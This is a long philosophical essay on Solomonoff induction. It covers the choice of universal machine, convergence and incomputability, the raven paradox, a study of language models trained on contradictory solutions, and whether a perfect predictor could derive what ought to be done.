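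They also tested a greyscale picture of a mouse. The shortest description they found kept the whole picture, which suggests that it contained hardly any noise. Yet they could discard more than half of its information before the picture looked much worse, even though the discarded detail was structure.

Lossy compression therefore needs a distortion measure, a rule for how much each kind of change matters. De Rooij and Vitányi counted flipped pixels for the cross, measured differences in brightness for the mouse, and counted inserted, deleted and changed characters for a misspelt passage of Oscar Wilde. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, write that choosing such a measure usually means selecting which aspects of the data are relevant. They give the example of a sound file, from which a compressor can remove very high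 frequencies because people can't hear them. A biologist using the same recording to study bats would want to keep those frequencies.

The recording and its shortest program are the same in both cases. A predictor might learn from other data that people can't hear a bat's call, or that biologists study bats. But deciding whether a particular copy should serve the listener or the biologist requires a normative assumption about what the copy is for. Solomonoff induction doesn't require this choice because it keeps every detail, but anyone who replaces it with a lossy method has to decide which errors matter.

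## In what sense are its predictions true?

The claim that Solomonoff induction finds the truth can mean that its probabilities approach those of the process that generates the data, that the program with the most weight describes how the world works, or that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Solomonoff's convergence theorem supports only the first of these, and only when the process is computable.

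### Approaching the true probabilities

If a computable source gives each day a 70 per cent chance of rain, M's forecasts approach 0.7. They become true in the sense that they match the chances, although any particular day may still be dry. Rathmanner and Hutter add that, with probability one, M's probability for any event in the infinite future, not just the next symbol, also approaches its true value. An example of such an event is "there will never be another dry day".

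Some proponents of Solomonoff induction regard the assumption that the data come from a computable source as very weak, because every physical system we know of follows precise rules that a program could carry out. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sees little ground for the assumption. Computability concerns what we can calculate, and decades of debate have not shown that nature must be computable.

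M can learn to predict some incomputable sources. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are incomputable, because there are more numbers than programs, so a coin's exact bias might well be incomputable. Laplace's rule assigns heads the probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) after s heads and f tails. A short program can calculate this, and the forecasts approach the coin's bias whatever it is. By dominance, M's total log loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant, so M's forecasts approach the bias too. Rathmanner and Hutter state the general result that M converges on the source in this sense if any computable predictor does.

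M fails completely on other sequences, such as one in which the next symbol is always the one M gave the lower probability. Its log loss is at least one bit on every symbol, and its predictions never converge. No program can generate this sequence, because M's predictions converge on any sequence that a program can generate.

### Different programs with the same output

Suppose a 200-bit program calculates where the planets will appear in the night sky from their orbits around the Sun, and a 210-bit program calculates the same positions from a model in which everything moves around a fixed Earth. (The lengths are invented.) Because their outputs never differ, Bayes' rule always multiplies their weights by the same amount, and no observation can change the ratio between them. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one both before the first observation and after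 a thousand years of astronomy.

M's success is also no evidence for or against chance in the world. M can be defined as a sum over deterministic programs or as a mixture of random processes, and both definitions give the same forecasts. Someone who thinks coin tosses are random can therefore use the same M as someone who thinks a hidden string of bits fixes them in advance.

A program's instructions also don't determine what its numbers represent. A program that multiplies two numbers may be calculating force from mass and acceleration, or electrical power from current and voltage. The arithmetic is the same, so a physicist has to interpret the numbers.

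Instrumentalists about science accept all this, because they regard a theory as a tool for predicting observations. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this view, arguing that from a purely utilitarian standpoint only the predictions matter, since decisions depend on them and scientists often overturn the models. Solomonoff had similar sympathies. In a 1997 passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he recalls liking a method of Carnap's because it went from data to probabilities without considering theories.

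Realists think that a successful theory also describes what exists. Li and Vitányi, whose textbook Sterkenburg quotes, come closer to this view when they connect compressing a phenomenon better with having learned more about it. Rathmanner and Hutter lean towards realism when they discuss Copernicus. Greek astronomers kept the Earth at the centre by adding epicycles, circles that move on other circles, until the model fitted the observations. Such a complicated hypothesis has a long program and therefore a low prior, so the simpler Sun-centred model deserves far more belief.

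How much this example supports realism depends on what the epicycles predict. If they fit only the old tables, new observations will refute them and the Sun-centred model will predict better. If they fit all future observations too, the Sun-centred model's only advantage is that it is shorter. A realist can fairly reply that a short program reveals structure in the record, such as the planets' regular periods, because most records have no short program. But every program with the same output captures those periods. To conclude that the Sun is really at the centre, the realist needs the further premise that shorter programs are more likely to match the world's inner workings.

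### Are simpler hypotheses more likely to be true?

Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more probability, but this is an assumption of the method, so it can't count as a finding. Sterkenburg examines an argument, suggested in many writings, that the convergence theorem justifies this assumption. According to the argument, Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and the theorem proves that they are reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

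Sterkenburg's objection uses the exact equivalence between the two definitions of M. Solomonoff's predictors are the Bayesian mixtures that give some weight to every lower semicomputable hypothesis. Describing them as "preferring simplicity" is therefore another way of stating the assumption that the source is in that class. The theorem proves only that the predictors are reliable if this assumption is correct, which is true of any Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses, whichever hypotheses it gives most weight.

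Suppose a predictor mixes three hypotheses, one short, one medium and one long, with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the short one is true, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most -log2 0.7, or about 0.5 bits. If the priors are reversed, so that the short hypothesis gets 0.1 and the long one 0.7, this limit rises to about 3.3 bits, but the forecasts still converge. If the long hypothesis is true, the reversed priors do better. A preference for simplicity therefore affects which truths the predictor learns with little excess loss, but the theorem doesn't show that simple hypotheses are true more often.

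Any choice of priors must mildly favor shorter hypotheses. Priors can't add up to more than one, so only finitely many hypotheses can have a prior above one in a million, and all sufficiently long ones must fall below that. But someone could still give a particular short hypothesis a prior of one in a billion and a particular long one a prior of a half.

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter restates the case in terms of dominance. Dominance makes M provably reliable, and M has this property whether we describe it by program lengths or as a mixture. Sterkenburg also points out that every predictor favours short descriptions in some code, because any set of probabilities corresponds to a code. For a gambler who expects tails after every run of five heads, the corresponding code gives that pattern a short description. Saying that a predictor prefers simplicity therefore tells us little unless we specify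 the code.

Rathmanner and Hutter had already offered a different defence in 2011. They start with equal weights for all inputs of a given length and derive program weights that favour short programs. A preference for simplicity thus follows from indifference and logic, and they call this a fundamental justification for Ockham's razor.

Indifference, however, depends on which possibilities one treats as equally likely, as their own urn example shows. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white balls. If every possible number of black balls is equally likely, the probability of drawing exactly 500 is about 0.1 per cent. If every possible sequence of colours is equally likely, that probability is about 2.5 per cent, and drawing 1,000 black balls in a row becomes almost impossible. They argue that the universal prior largely avoids this problem, because it changes little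 when someone redescribes the hypotheses. But it still applies indifference to the programs of one particular machine, and those programs differ from machine to machine.

A stronger argument for the universal prior is that any other reasonable prior gives error bounds that are about the same or worse. A cautious predictor therefore has good reason to choose it, since it can't do much worse than the alternatives. But this guarantee is about losses, and it would hold even if most true hypotheses were long.

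Some evidence suggests that simple patterns are common in the actual world. Compression methods that look for small patterns repeated at different scales work particularly well on pictures of natural scenery, and researchers who counted numbers on web pages found that simple ones occur more often. But using this evidence to predict that simple patterns will stay common is itself an induction, so the evidence can't justify induction to someone who doubts it.

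### Two universal machines that disagree

The invariance theorem limits how much K can change between two universal machines. Similarly, the probabilities that M assigns to any string under two given machines differ by at most a constant factor, though even a small factor can reverse a forecast.

Take the earlier example of the 6-bit program A, "repeat 01", and the 12-bit program B, "print 010101, then only 1s". Their machine, which we can call U, gives the next 0 a probability of about 98.5 per cent. Now build a machine V that begins by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, V prints 010101 and then only 1s. If it is 1, V runs the rest of the input on U. V is also universal, because it can run any program for U at a cost of one extra bit. On V,

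M(010101) = 1/2 + 2^(-7) + 2^(-13) = 4161/8192

M(0101010) = 2^(-7) = 64/8192

M(0|010101) = 64/4161, or about 1.5 per cent.

So V gives a probability of about 98.5 per cent that the next symbol is 1. The two machines apply the same rule to the same six symbols, but assign equally high probabilities to opposite predictions.

If the next symbol is 0, V's shortcut no longer fits the record. Every remaining program has exactly half the weight it has on U, so the two machines make the same predictions from then on. But we could have built V with a shortcut for a million symbols of the pattern followed by only 1s, and it would then make its confident mistake after the millionth symbol. For any finite record and either next symbol, we can build a universal machine that predicts that symbol.

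Once we fix two machines, one constant bounds the ratio between their probabilities for every string, but if we fix only the string, no constant bounds that ratio for every choice of machines. U gives a typical record of a thousand fair coin tosses a probability of roughly 2^(-1000), whereas a machine with a one-bit shortcut for that record gives it at least 1/2. Sterkenburg's chapter states that the ratio between two machines' probabilities for a given string "can be literally anything".

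When a computable source generates the data, forecasts from both machines approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper suggested that the forecasts always come together as the data grow. The 2026 chapter corrects this: on some sequences, two machines' forecasts never come together. Even for computable sources, the agreement holds for M itself, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that computable approximations to M do not always converge.

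Rathmanner and Hutter reply that machines like V are unnatural. Giving a long, complicated string a one-bit code is like building an arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. Nobody would assign such a code without knowing the string in advance. They suggest calling a machine natural if some agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. They concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that looking for the most natural one is circular.

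V also passes the test, because an interpreter for V on U needs little more than program B, which is 12 bits long. A short interpreter rules out a built-in bias towards a very complicated string, but a few bits of bias are enough to decide a forecast from six symbols. Solomonoff spent a long time looking for an objective machine. According to Sterkenburg, he eventually accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of the predictor's prior information.

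### When a black raven lowers belief that all ravens are black

The philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that seeing an F that is G always supports the hypothesis that all Fs are Gs, so each black raven supports "all ravens are black". This principle leads to a paradox. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should support it too. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that M avoids the paradox because it doesn't obey Nicod's principle.

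In the paper, each observation is one of four symbols: a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. M's belief in the hypothesis that all ravens are black is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that never print a non-black raven. The paper's first example uses a universal machine with built-in biases, much like V. It puts a weight of 1/2 on "only non-black non-ravens", 1/4 on "only black ravens" and almost 1/4 on "one black raven, then only non-black ravens". All other programs share the rest, which we can set at 1 per cent.

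The initial belief that all ravens are black is at least 75 per cent, and its main support is the hypothesis "only non-black non-ravens". Observing a black raven refutes that hypothesis and leaves two programs of nearly equal weight that disagree about the next raven. The belief then drops to 53 per cent at most.

The effect doesn't depend on that machine. Leike and Hutter divide the programs that fit the record so far according to what they do next:

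- A and B are the weights of programs that print a different symbol from the one observed. Those in A never print a non-black raven, and those in B do at some point.
- C and D are the weights of programs that print the observed symbol. Those in C never print a non-black raven, and those in D do later.
- E is the weight of programs that print nothing more. They never print a non-black raven, so they count in the hypothesis's favour.

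The belief is (A + C + E)/(A + B + C + D + E) before the observation and C/(C + D) after it. The belief falls exactly when D(A + E) is greater than BC. In the example, A is 1/2, C and D are both about 1/4, and B and E are close to zero.

Suppose that the true sequence is computable and every raven in it is black. Leike and Hutter prove that M's belief that all ravens are black still falls infinitely often, because some programs stop printing. A program that prints the right sequence and then a wrong symbol at step t has to encode t, so A and B are tiny when t has no short description. But a program can get stuck at such a step without encoding it. Before printing each symbol, it searches for a short description of the step number, and at the first step that has none it searches forever. These programs make E large enough to lower the belief when the next symbol rules them out. If we rescale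 M so that its forecasts add up to one, E disappears, and the belief falls only finitely many times.

In both versions the belief tends to 100 per cent, but the remaining doubt shrinks so slowly that no computable upper bound on it tends to zero. M may therefore predict the next raven's colour very well long before it assigns a probability near 100 per cent to the generalisation about all ravens.

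Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's principle is wrong, citing an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven, which is about ten times as likely in the second world. If the two worlds were equally likely beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. The example is convincing as a case against the principle but less so as a defence of M's endless violations of it, which come from programs that stop printing and have nothing to do with how common ravens are.

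### Do language models favour true statements?

A language model learns by reducing its log loss on text, so its training is also a search for a shorter code. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this makes models favour correct answers when their training text contradicts itself. The main experiment used 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and coherent in another, where a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

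Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent, while smaller models did not favour the correct solution. With coherent errors, the scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent across four sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter, so these models did not really favour either kind of solution.

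A common alternative measure compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. On this measure, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution 87.4 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates how strongly the model favours correct solutions. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among ten wrong ones, the correct solution has the higher probability in every comparison, even though an error is just as likely as a correct answer.

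Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. They scored about 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against a coherent rule. When one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that the models could learn to predict it, the score fell to between 43 and 45 per cent. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the error the digit selected, and the lower score may only reflect greater uncertainty in their arithmetic predictions.

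The first version of the paper attributed the preference for truth to compression, on the theory that a false system with a longer description would lose more probability. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that had to store between 1 and 64 constants. The correct solution's share didn't rise with the number of constants, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. The rule with one constant was also an exception to the main result, since the correct solution scored 55.6 per cent against it at 86 million parameters. These models failed to filter out consistent or learnable falsehoods, though not in every case.

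The 50 per cent baseline is also the correct forecast of this training text, in which half the solutions are wrong. A score of 59 per cent is therefore a small error in predicting the text, in favour of the true solutions. When Krestnikov increased the share of solutions produced by the coherent false rule to 80 per cent, the models preferred the false solution in 90 per cent of comparisons. M would also come to favour the false solution if a computable process kept producing it 80 per cent of the time. Its probability for that solution would approach 80 per cent, which is an accurate forecast of the text even though the solution is mathematically wrong.

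## Ought anyone to predict this way?

According to the convergence theorem, M's forecasts become accurate whenever a computable process produces the data. Solomonoff went further in 1997, writing that algorithmic probability (another name for M) can serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems even though it is incomputable. If M is a gold standard, people ought to judge other methods by it. A theorem about losses can't establish that epistemic norm without a further premise.

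### Arguments for the standard

One argument for predicting with M starts from dominance, which guarantees that M's total log loss exceeds that of any rival in its class by at most a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work, because the world may be too irregular, but he tried to show that induction will succeed if success is possible. Similarly, if any method in the class predicts a sequence with low total loss, so does M. Someone who wants low losses and doesn't know which method will achieve them therefore has a reason to choose M. The argument depends on the person wanting low losses, and the mathematics doesn't establish that premise.

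In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter derive the method from demands on an agent's behaviour. A hidden program on a particular universal machine produces a sequence, and the agent has to guess a program. Its reward depends on both the guess and the true program. They make four demands:

- Computability: the guess must be a program that produces the predicted symbols.
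- Rationality: the agent's decisions about which bets to accept must be consistent.
- Indifference: before any data arrive, the choice may depend only on the lengths of the programs and the rewards.
- Time consistency: if a new symbol agrees with the chosen program and the rewards stay the same, the agent must keep its choice.

Under the rationality demand, an agent that accepts two bets must also accept them together, and must accept any multiple of either. It must also take any bet that is certain to win. Suppose an agent would accept one bet that wins £3 if it rains and loses £3 if it doesn't, and another that loses £4 if it rains and wins £2 if it doesn't. Together, the bets lose £1 whatever the weather. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent without such inconsistencies acts as if it gave each program a probability and maximised its expected reward. The proof assumes that the stakes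 shrink towards zero along the list of programs. Indifference then fixes the initial probabilities. Time consistency requires the agent to update by Bayes' rule, because a new symbol must not change the relative weights of the programs that still fit the data.

All four demands are norms, because they concern how an agent should choose. Computability is also partly descriptive, since the set-up assumes that a program actually produces the sequence. The derivation shows that anyone who accepts these norms is committed to Solomonoff induction on that machine. It doesn't cross Hume's is–ought gap, because it starts from norms, and someone can reject one of them without making a factual error. For example, a cautious person may accept a favourable bet of £1 but refuse the same bet at £100,000. This breaks the rule about multiples, unless the rewards already measure how much each extra pound matters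 to that person.

Indifference is harder to defend because its results depend on how one describes the possibilities, as with the urn of black and white balls. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this and narrow the choice to descriptions based on universal machines. But they take the machine as given, so two agents, one using the earlier machine U and the other using V, can both meet all four demands and make opposite forecasts.

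### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 against Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam set two conditions for a universal method. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method meets both. In the version that Neth gives in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, one takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence to defeat it:

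1. Start with 0.
2. Calculate the probability that the predictor gives to 1 as the next symbol.
3. If this is less than one half, add a 1. Otherwise, add a 0.
4. Return to step 2 and continue forever.

The predictor is computable, so a program can carry out these steps, which makes the sequence computable too. After the first symbol, the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on each symbol. Another predictor that runs the program for the sequence loses nothing.

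We can defeat Laplace's rule, for example, by choosing 1 as the next symbol whenever the rule gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. After the initial 0, the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. After 01, the probability is 1/2, so the next symbol is 0. After 010, it is 2/5, so the next symbol is 1. Continuing this way produces 01 repeated forever. The rule only counts zeros and ones, so its forecasts stay near one half even after a million symbols. A better predictor could learn the alternation by also looking at the previous symbol, but the same steps would produce a different sequence that defeats it.

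M learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives a short proof using dominance. If M's forecasts were computable, some program would generate the sequence that defeats M. Suppose that program is 500 bits long. M then gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(-500), because the program is part of the sum. But each symbol after the first at least halves M's probability, so after 502 symbols it is at most 2^(-501), which contradicts the lower bound.

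The conflict between Putnam's conditions also appears outside sequence prediction. Putnam wanted an inductive logic to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take this to require at least the language of arithmetic. They examine a standard framework from 1982 that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When Mercier and colleagues weaken the framework to depend on what is provable, some of the probabilities it allows become definable, but they still aren't computable.

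### Computable only in the limit

A program's estimates of a string's weight under M can only rise towards the true value, but a forecast is a ratio of two such weights, so its estimate can move in either direction. Suppose a search has found only programs A and B from the earlier example, which put the probability of the next 0 at 98.5 per cent. The search then finds a slow 5-bit program that prints 010101 followed by a 1. This program's weight is 128/4096, so the estimate falls to 64/193, or about 33 per cent. Another discovery could raise it again.

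M's forecasts are limit-computable: a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can generally tell how close the current estimate is. Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that no program can produce estimates of these forecasts that converge and only rise. Suppose a program could. It could then print 1s until it found that M gives another 1 a probability above one half, print a 0, and start again. The search would always succeed, because M eventually learns any unbroken run of 1s. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would be wrong on it infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

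Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal model must be at least limit-computable, because an ideal that an ordinary machine can't approximate is useless. M is limit-computable, but a variant that leaves out every program that eventually stops printing is not, at least on some universal machines.

Sterkenburg points out that passing the test doesn't make the predictor usable. A forecaster has to announce tomorrow's chance of rain before tomorrow, so the search must stop by then. If a computable rule decides when to stop, such as "after one hour", the forecaster is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, a computer can't carry out the method.

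### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known objections to Solomonoff induction are that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and that M is incomputable. Defenders reply to the first that forecasts from different machines converge, and to the second that we can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that they can't rely on both replies, because approximations need not converge with each other.

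The convergence result requires that neither of two predictors gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. Versions of M on different universal machines meet this condition, but two computable probability distributions may not. Every computable distribution gives probability zero to the infinite sequence that defeats it, because each symbol after the first multiplies the sequence's probability by a half or less. Another computable distribution may well give that sequence a positive probability.

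Suppose one forecaster uses Laplace's rule, and another gives half the prior weight to that rule and half to "repeat 01 forever". After 010101, the first gives a 50 per cent probability that the next digit is 0, and the second gives more than 99 per cent. If the alternation continues, the first forecaster's probability for the correct next digit stays near 50 per cent while the second's approaches 100. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one distribution gives positive probability to an event to which another gives zero probability, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

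Accepting only approximations that agree about what is impossible would avoid this, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences. Solomonoff induction was meant to assume nothing stronger than computability.

Neth also considers a defender who says that M gives their real probabilities and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could have an incomputable prior, but doubts that a physical agent can. It is also unclear how much the reply would achieve, because the agent still announces and acts on the approximation's forecasts and so suffers the approximation's losses.

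Using M itself instead of an approximation raises a different problem. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that the constant in M's error bound depends on the universal machine and can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. Convergence eventually makes the choice of machine harmless, but this may happen too late for any forecast we need.

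### Does an unreachable ideal give any guidance?

A defender could accept all this and still say that we ought to approximate M as closely as we can. Sterkenburg replies that this advice excludes almost nothing. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and set a limit on the search so that the predictor counts as an approximation to M. Laplace's rule and a gambler's rule of expecting tails after five heads would both qualify.

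We could add that some machines are more natural than others, or that some approximations work better on the data we usually see. According to Sterkenburg, these would be arguments for particular assumptions about the data. M's guarantee of learning every computable pattern can't support them, because no computable approximation has it. That leaves the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a method makes and where they are likely to hold.

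In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2021), Jennifer Rose Carr defends norms that no human can meet. A common objection is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Carr replies that what a person "can" do depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six, and at twenty to six Kerry is an hour away. It is still true that Kerry ought to return the books by six, and also true that, given the distance, Kerry ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. In the same way, a person ought to draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs and, given a limited memory, ought to reason well from what they remember.

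If Carr is right, M's incomputability doesn't disqualify it as an ideal. But a library that sets a due date also has a rule for people who miss it. The convergence and dominance theorems provide no similar rule for a forecaster who falls short of M because they have only one computer and one hour.

Carr also warns that the second-best option need not be the one closest to the ideal. In one example, someone jumps straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, and a perfect reasoner could make it, but by ordinary standards we would call it a lucky guess and tell the person to work through a proof. People with limited abilities need to check each other's reasoning, so their standards can prohibit steps that the ideal allows. This supports Sterkenburg's doubt about using closeness to M as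 a guide.

The choice of machine is a further problem for M as an ideal of this kind. Carr values ideal norms because they don't depend on convention, whereas the standards we use for limited reasoners partly do. But even a reasoner with unlimited computing power has to choose a machine for Solomonoff induction, because infinitely many universal machines have the same guarantees. If a community settles on one machine so that its members can agree, that choice is a convention, like driving on the left.

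### Does every factual claim depend on a norm?

So far, the question has been whether facts about prediction can support an "ought". The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that there is also a dependence in the opposite direction, because anyone who justifies a factual claim must already accept some norms. For example, a mathematician who believes a theorem because she checked the proof relies on having read the symbols according to their agreed meanings, gone through every step and remembered the earlier ones correctly. If she didn't accept that she ought to do these things, she would have no good reason to trust the result. The same applies to instruments and the senses. Someone who reports what a rain gauge shows relies on the gauge to work as it ought to.

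Critics reply that a system can predict well without representing any norm. A cat uses its eyes to avoid furniture and presumably has no views about what eyes are for. A program that proves arithmetic theorems would prove the same ones whether or not it was part of a larger system with goals. A computer approximating M likewise only adds and divides weights.

Taylor answers that the argument concerns reasoners who can ask why their beliefs are likely to be correct. The theorem-proving program can't ask this, but the mathematician who relies on it can, and she has to follow norms in deciding whether to trust it. This makes the argument more plausible but narrower, since it then applies to people who defend M's forecasts and not to the calculation that produces them.

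The word "ought" is also weaker here than in most moral arguments. Taylor counts someone as accepting that they ought to do something if they are determined to do it. A critic can say that an "ought" in this sense only describes what careful reasoners try to do. Even if "one ought to check proofs carefully" is a norm, it doesn't determine what a mathematician should prove or how they should treat other people. Taylor doesn't claim that every "ought" follows from an "is", so the argument is compatible with Hume's observation.

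Someone looking for such a norm in Solomonoff induction could point to the choice of universal machine. The predictor can't make a forecast without one, and no observation supplies it. Whether the choice is a normative assumption depends on how a person defends it. "We ought to start from the simplest machine" is a normative claim about rationality. "Data in this field usually have short programs on this machine" is a descriptive claim, and supporting it would require evidence and an earlier method of weighing that evidence. Neither claim is part of the predictor, so its forecasts are the same under either defense.

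### Do epistemic norms depend on wanting the truth?

On one view, epistemic norms are conditional. "You ought to trust this forecaster" means roughly that if you want accurate beliefs, trusting the forecaster is a good way to get them. Similarly, "you ought to take the motorway" assumes you want to arrive quickly. This view fits Solomonoff's remark that the only consideration that matters in arguing for his methods is whether they give good probabilities.

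Carr works with a related view, in which true belief is the ultimate aim and rationality is valuable only as a means to it. On this view, the aim belongs to belief in general, so the norms still apply to someone who stops caring about the truth.

The rival view is that epistemic norms apply whatever anyone wants. Suppose a football fan is avoiding the score of a match she plans to watch later, but sees it in a headline. She didn't want to know, but she now has good reason to believe that her team lost. A defender of the conditional view can reply that she still wants accurate beliefs in general, though it is hard to see that she wants one in this case. Treating rationality as a means to truth leads to another difficulty. Suppose a scientist can win a large grant only by convincing herself of something that the evidence contradicts, and the grant would lead to hundreds of discoveries. Holding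 the false belief would make her beliefs more accurate overall, but it still seems unreasonable. Carr names the philosopher Selim Berker among the critics of explaining epistemic norms by their results.

The rival view has to explain which standard applies to everyone, and it can't settle this by showing that a standard scores best by its own measure. For example, U and V make opposite forecasts after 010101, each with a probability of about 98.5 per cent. By U's probabilities, a forecaster can expect to lose about 0.1 bits on the next symbol by using U and about 5.9 bits by using V. By V's probabilities, the figures are reversed. Each machine's probabilities favour using that machine, so they don't help someone who hasn't yet chosen between the two.

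The conditional view avoids this difficulty, but it requires us to say exactly what the person wants. M's guarantees limit total loss over an unlimited future, but they don't limit the time needed to calculate a forecast. Most people want good forecasts soon. In the earlier example of a 100-bit program for the chances of rain, the expected total squared error was at most about 69. Seven completely wrong forecasts add only 14, so M could be wrong every day this week and stay within the limit. A person who wants to know whether it will rain on Thursday needs some other reason to trust the prior.

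## Could a perfect predictor discover what ought to be done?

Suppose someone solved the problems with M's prior and its incomputability, and gave the resulting predictor a record of everything people have ever said and done, including every sermon, court judgment, apology and philosophy lecture. The predictor could forecast which acts people will call wrong, how they will react to a broken promise, and whether they will keep their own promises. These forecasts only describe what people will say, judge and do, so a practical norm would have to come from something more.

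### Predicting a jury

A nurse is on trial for giving a dying patient a fatal dose at the patient's request, and nobody disputes the facts. The predictor gives a 90 per cent probability that the jury will acquit, and its forecasts for similar trials have been accurate. Someone who believes that ending a life is always wrong and someone who thinks the nurse acted well can both accept this figure. They disagree about whether the jury ought to acquit, and the forecast does not settle that question.

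Asking the predictor directly doesn't help. If we add the question "Was the verdict right?" to the record, the predictor assigns a probability to each possible next word. A 70 per cent probability for "yes" means that "yes" is likely to come next in a record like this one.

Suppose that, on equally strong evidence, juries in one town convict 80 per cent of defendants from the east side and 50 per cent of those from the west side, and that equal numbers come from each. If a predictor gave every defendant the average, 65 per cent, its log loss would be about 0.07 bits per trial higher than if it used the two separate rates, so M has to learn the juries' prejudice to predict well. The descriptive claim that a defendant's address affects the verdict is then well supported, but the forecasts would be just as accurate if the practical norm "the address ought not to affect the verdict" were false.

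Predictions can still help a jury decide what happened. A forecast that a DNA test will match someone else is a good reason to doubt that the defendant is guilty. But the nurse's jury already knows what happened and has to decide what to do about it.

### Tea-drinking and New Zealanders

A conclusion follows from premises only if it must be true whenever they are. "The jury will acquit" is consistent with both "the jury ought to acquit" and "the jury ought to convict", so neither follows from it. Adding more descriptive premises doesn't seem to change this.

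The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published apparent counterexamples in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, presents two of Prior's arguments as a dilemma:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
2. Tea-drinking is not common in England. Either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Therefore, they ought to be shot.

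Both arguments are valid. If the "either-or" sentence is a moral claim, the first argument derives a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, the second derives a moral claim from two non-moral premises.

Neither argument gives anyone a reason to shoot New Zealanders. In the first, the conclusion is true because tea-drinking is common. In the second, someone who accepts the "either–or" premise only because they think tea-drinking is common must give up that premise on learning that it isn't. But Prior's arguments show that "no ought from an is" needs a more careful statement.

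Pigden's 1989 solution is that the argument remains valid if we replace the moral part of the first conclusion with anything, such as "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Gerhard Schurz later proved a related result for logics that treat "ought" as a logical term like "not" or "all". In those logics, we can replace whatever follows "ought" in the conclusion, so the first argument remains valid with "New Zealanders ought to be pampered" in its conclusion.

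### Changing the norms and nothing else

Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, gives a proof that also covers other gaps in logic. The proof uses models made up of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some worlds are "superb", meaning everything in them is as it ought to be. An act ought to happen if it happens in every superb world.

Russell calls a sentence normative if, in some model, changing which worlds are superb can turn it from true to false, even though the worlds and everything that happens in them stay the same. For example, suppose a model has two worlds, and the jury acquits in the actual one and convicts in the other. "The jury ought to acquit" is true if only the actual world is superb and false if only the other one is, so it is normative. "The jury acquits" is true in both cases, so it is descriptive.

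The theorem states that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion stays true whichever worlds are superb. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and changing the superb worlds makes the conclusion false.
2. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the change.
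3. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, which means that the argument is invalid.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, the "either–or" sentence is true whichever worlds are superb. The second argument's premises are normative when taken together. If tea-drinking isn't common, they are both true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, which depends on which worlds are superb.

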